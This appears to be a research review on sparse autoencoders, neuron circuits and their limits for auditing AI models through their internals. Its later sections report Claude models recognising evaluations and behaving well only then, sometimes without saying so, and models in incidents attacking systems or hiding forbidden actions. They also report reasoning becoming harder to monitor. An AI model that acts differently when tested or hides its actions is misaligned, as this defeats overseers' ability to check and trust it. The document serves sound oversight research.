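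About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. All the tests ran on the original model, so RelP changed only which neurons were chosen. Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs had therefore come from the attribution method, much as calcium-event detection software accounted for part of the selectivity of mouse neurons.

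The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. However, the SAEs in the comparison decomposed MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, not the MLP activations themselves. An SAE trained on those activations might still give smaller circuits than the neurons do. The main comparison also covers only one rule of grammar.

A more complicated example used the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense together, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

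A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. One of the most important neurons for agreement had positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Reaching a faithfulness of just over 80% took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, or about 100 per neuron.

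### Few that matter, many that are active

A circuit can be small even when many neurons are active. Suppose an MLP has 1,000 neurons that take the value 5 on every test sentence and three that respond to whether the subject is plural. All 1,003 are active, but fixing the 1,000 at their average changes nothing, so the circuit contains only three neurons. Conversely, if each of 300 sentences activated only three neurons, but a different three each time, activity would be extremely sparse and the circuit for the whole task might need 900 neurons.

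The measure m further narrows the set of neurons counted, because it subtracts the score of one verb form from that of the other. A neuron that raises both scores equally isn't counted, even if the model can't produce a verb without it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons across all layers are enough for agreement, but Szatkowski and colleagues could remove only 52% of the model's MLP activations before its general accuracy fell by more than 1%. That leaves about 6,900 neurons per layer on an average token. Part of the difference arises because they set activations to zero, which is harsher than fixing them at their average. Arora and colleagues also tried setting neurons outside the circuit to zero, and MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, but that result again concerns one task.

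### Networks trained to be sparse

Training can make neurons much less active, sometimes without a penalty on activity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct images from noisy copies. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each image.

When a neuron's input is far below zero, noise rarely pushes it above the ReLU threshold, so the neuron usually outputs nothing. Near the threshold, ReLU cuts off the downward fluctuations and lets the upward ones through, which raises the neuron's average output. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average rises by 0.40 for an input at the threshold and by 0.008 for an input two standard deviations below it. Training therefore favors neurons that stay well below the threshold most of the time and jump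 well above it when needed. It also favors neurons that respond to different things, because their errors are then less likely to add up.

When the networks were trained directly on pixels, many of their neurons learned edge-like filters similar to those in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model, even though the training objective had no sparsity term. An L1 penalty often leaves some neurons permanently inactive, but that didn't happen here. Networks pretrained with noise stayed sparse after the noise was removed, and they lost performance only at the highest noise levels. These networks are sparse partly because sparse neurons block noise, so their sparsity doesn't directly measure how many features an image contains.

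A direct penalty during training can also make a language model's neurons sparse. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU in the gate and an L1 penalty on the MLP activations. More than 99% of the activations became zero, with a negligible effect on performance in later tests. The densest tokens often had orders of magnitude more active neurons than the average token. An SAE uses the same kind of penalty, but here it acts on the model itself, which has to compute with the few nonzero activations that remain.

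Sparse connections take far more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few entries of the residual stream. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also directly limited the share of units that could be active to about one in four.

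On 20 simple tasks with Python code, circuits in these models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 units and nine connections in total, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial share of the non-zero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

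Sparse weights also prevent the network from rotating the residual stream freely, because a rotation would turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with few zeros. This gives the entries of the stream a special role that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Consistent with this, the kurtosis of the stream rose as Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Some of the inefficiency comes from hardware built for dense matrices and from training methods that leave many neurons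 unused. The rest may arise because ordinary networks benefit from dense connections, which could let them represent more features or compute in ways that have no sparse equivalent.

A weight-sparse model shows that a sparse mechanism can do a task, but an ordinary model may do it differently. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the activation for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. But training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and each bridge is itself a kind of SAE, with a sparse encoder and a linear decoder, so the test relies on some of the assumptions that measuring neurons was meant to avoid.

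Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models without using a bridge. In the sparse model, a circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. The dense models may use the same averaging method, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

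## What does the answer change for oversight based on model internals?

Mechanistic oversight means checking what an AI system is doing by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs. Whether an overseer needs to know if the model's features are sparse depends on what they want to conclude. They can build an alarm for harmful requests without knowing this, but they can't certify that a model has no hidden aim.

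- **Detecting a named property**, such as harmful intent, takes only a signal that predicts the property on the inputs that matter. The signal may be dense, and the network need not use it.
- **Proposing properties** that nobody has named takes candidates that people can understand and then check. Some candidates may be wrong, and the tool may miss others.
- **Ruling something out**, or claiming that a list of active features explains a decision, takes a dictionary that is close to complete and that the network computes with.

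### A decision that the feature list doesn't explain

Suppose a company uses a model to approve payments, and the model approves a payment when this score is above zero:

score = f₁ − 2f₂ + g

Here f₁ is the strength of a feature for a valid invoice, and f₂ is that of a feature for an amount over the limit. An SAE has a latent for each. The last term, g, is the contribution of the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. If a payment has a valid invoice but is over the limit, f₁ and f₂ are both 1. The contributions of the two latents then add up to −1, so an auditor who reads them expects the model to refuse the payment.

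The missing term could come from a rare feature. Let g be 3 when the money goes to one particular firm, which happens once in 100,000 payments, and 0 otherwise. A payment to that firm scores 2, so the model approves it. A latent for the firm would hardly reduce the SAE's average error, so training is unlikely to create one. An auditor who samples 10,000 payments also has a 90% chance of seeing none to that firm.

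Dense structure could have the same effect. Suppose the SAE omits a vector of length 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, so that its component along each has a typical size of 0.1. If the network multiplies one of these components by 20, g has a typical size of 2. If g follows a bell curve around zero, it exceeds 1 and reverses the refusal for about 31% of such payments. Reconstruction error measures the size of the missing part but not the weight the network gives it.

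Neither case interferes with detection or discovery. With labelled examples, a probe on the raw activations can learn to recognise payments to the firm. The latent for excessive amounts still gives the auditor a real property to investigate. The only false claims are that the two latents explain the decision and that the recipient plays no part in it.

### Detecting a named property

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better detectors than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe on raw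 activations, including logistic regression.

With so many SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe would win on many tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore, for each task, picked the method that scored best on validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Mislabelled training data and changed inputs make validation scores misleading, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with mislabelled data and often did worse on changed inputs.

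A plausible description of a latent can mislead. For example, one latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was inactive on the French phrase.

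SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. But the baselines still used only the last token. When a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to was added, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Among the SAEs, those with a higher L0 made better probes.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test requests contained jailbreaks (wordings designed to stop a model from refusing) that were not in the training data. Others were harmless but looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

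A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on this test. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better, because a probe with only a few latents has less room to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap between these probes and the linear probe.

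The success of a dense probe doesn't show that the network represents harmful intent densely. A linear probe can add up hundreds of sparse features, and people's idea of harmful intent may correspond to such a sum. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, made a related objection in the discussion of the DeepMind post. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones, so he doesn't think such experiments test whether SAEs decompose activations completely. The experiments are still good evidence about which detector to use.

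### From detecting a concept to steering the model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on detecting concepts and on steering, which means changing activations so that the model's text expresses a chosen concept. The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote texts with and without it, including misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

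| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

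Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the descriptions. The same dictionary's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent. However, simple word counts scored 0.914, so the task can't have required much understanding of the texts.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction can predict a concept very well even if pushing the activation along it does little to make the model express that concept. Choosing SAE latents by how accurately they detected concepts didn't improve steering.

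Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs by choosing latents differently. They used Stack Exchange posts, which users tag with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They also filtered out latents with little expected effect on the output. On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

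That comparison somewhat favors the SAEs. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new, simpler concepts, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with low and high L0 steered about equally well, so successful steering is not evidence that a particular level of sparsity is right for the network.

### Proposing properties that nobody has named

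Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these negative results concern tasks for which SAEs are poorly suited, namely detection and steering, where someone specifies the concept beforehand. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, for example by asking what makes readers click on some headlines more than others. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher did not know predicts clicks.

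An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain more information about a named concept than the activation does. But a probe needs labels for a concept before it can detect that concept, whereas an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to generate hypotheses about what predicts a headline's engagement or a congressional speaker's party.

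Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find a problem in their own data. In an early version of their experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed it.

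Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that appeared to respond to punctuation and could distinguish AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the data set more often ended with a full stop. They found another that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard data set labels as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the disputed sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the latent must have been less accurate on the undisputed sentences.

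Logistic regression could reveal both problems too. It flagged the mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already found both problems with the SAE, so they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give separate teams one tool each and a data set with faults they don't know about.

The candidates also need checking because automatic descriptions can be wrong. One latent identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". When the aim is discovery, such errors waste time but do little other harm, as long as someone tests each candidate on new examples.

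Marks sees more value in a use between discovery and control. Suppose a classifier of biographies relies on gender, and the developer has no data that separate gender from the property of interest. A person can read the descriptions of the latents and remove those related to gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

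### Ruling something out

Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. If networks compute with sparse features and a large enough dictionary can find them, a nearly complete list of those features is at least possible, though a vast number of rare features would make it slow to build. Dense computation spread over many directions would leave any such list incomplete.

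Current dictionaries are far from complete. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful intent on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations. The AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered until the inputs changed. An auditor who measured this drop only on familiar data would have missed the problem.

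An inactive latent doesn't prove that the model isn't using the corresponding feature. The living-room latent didn't activate on French text, and feature absorption can keep a general latent from activating even when the model uses the feature it represents. Small neuron circuits don't solve this problem, because they explain one contrast, such as "is" versus "are", rather than everything the model might do.

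Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He never relied on interpretability being complete.

### What laboratories do in 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change of emphasis at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

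One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report released with a model), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make monitoring activations more urgent. Lindsey also points to investigations of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator can form and test hypotheses about the cause of a known incident without a complete dictionary.

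Some of the most useful audit results have come from single directions. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its usual tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers needed a vector for only this one concept and didn't have to make any claim about the model's other features.

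Anthropic used a newer tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model under study learns to turn an activation into a text description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The text replaces an SAE's list of active latents, so there is no L0 to set.

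The tool revealed cases in which Claude treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the measured rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was about 4% on ordinary use, which served as the null baseline. It also changed as predicted when the auditors steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic.

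These checks are necessary because training rewards the descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not explicitly for being true. SAE training has the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods.

AI labs still study sparse decomposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs. Other researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found single neurons that generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training.

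Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model's failure to produce something is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, which is one reason to want to check the model's internals for whether knowledge is absent.

### Checks an auditor could require

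A developer who presents SAE latents as evidence should be able to supply some comparisons. If the latents are used as a detector, the developer mainly needs to test it on realistic new inputs and compare it with a simple probe. Claims about how the model works need more evidence than this.

| Check | What the auditor asks for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Random baselines | The same scores for an SAE with frozen random parts and for a model with random weights | Scores that don't depend on what the model learned |
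| Repeat seeds | The share of the cited latents that recur in other training runs | Conclusions that depend on one run |
| Dense comparison | A probe or steering vector from raw activations, tuned with equal effort | Credit for a sparse dictionary that the task doesn't need |
| Reported error | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction, and the loss on unfamiliar inputs | Lists of features that omit something important |
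| Causal tests | The effect of changing the latents, and of changing what the SAE omits | Latents that predict behaviour without affecting it |

Average interpretability scores can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. This SAE would have an excellent average score, so they recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

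A dictionary without dense latents is no evidence that the model lacks dense structure, because the developer can remove such latents by changing the penalty. The usual penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies, so ten latents that are active on half the tokens receive the same total penalty as 500 that are active on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each frequency, which largely eliminated the dense latents but slightly increased reconstruction error. One commenter objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace, in which case the new penalty would only split them into misleading pieces. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible.

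#### Knockoffs

An auditor who searches thousands of latents for ones that track a property will find some that do so by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents.

1. Generate a copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no information of its own about the property.
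2. Train one classifier on the real latents and the copies together.
3. For each latent j, compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ⱼ its weight on the copy.
4. Select the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

If a latent adds no information, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. The limit q is the highest average share of false discoveries that the auditor will accept.

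Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q at 10%, the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −t or lower, since (11 + 1)/129 is just under 10% and (12 + 1)/129 is just over.

The guarantee holds only if the copies behave statistically like the originals. Enkhbayar's copies follow a bell curve, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the true share of false discoveries could be higher. The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so it doesn't support his conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal.

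Even a valid selection would show only that a latent helps to predict the labels, not that the model uses it. The selected latents were also not all sparse, since seven of the ten with the highest W were active on more than half of the sentences. Choosing the most active latents beforehand made this more likely.

#### Changing the latents and changing the rest

Jørgensen and Hansen use a common procedure to test a latent's effect on the output. They compute the SAE's error e = x − x̂, set the latent to a new value, decode the result and add e back before the model continues. This avoids damage from an imperfect reconstruction, but it also preserves whatever the dictionary fails to capture, so a successful edit is no evidence that the dictionary is complete.

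To test completeness, an auditor could do the reverse, keeping the latents fixed and replacing e with the error from another input. If the decision often changes, the active latents don't fully explain it, although some changes could come from combinations of latents and error that never occur naturally. In the payment example, this swap would quickly expose the dense structure, because g differs from one payment to the next. It would probably miss the rare feature, because only one payment in 100,000 goes to the firm. To find that feature, the auditor would need a very large sample or a reason to suspect the firm.
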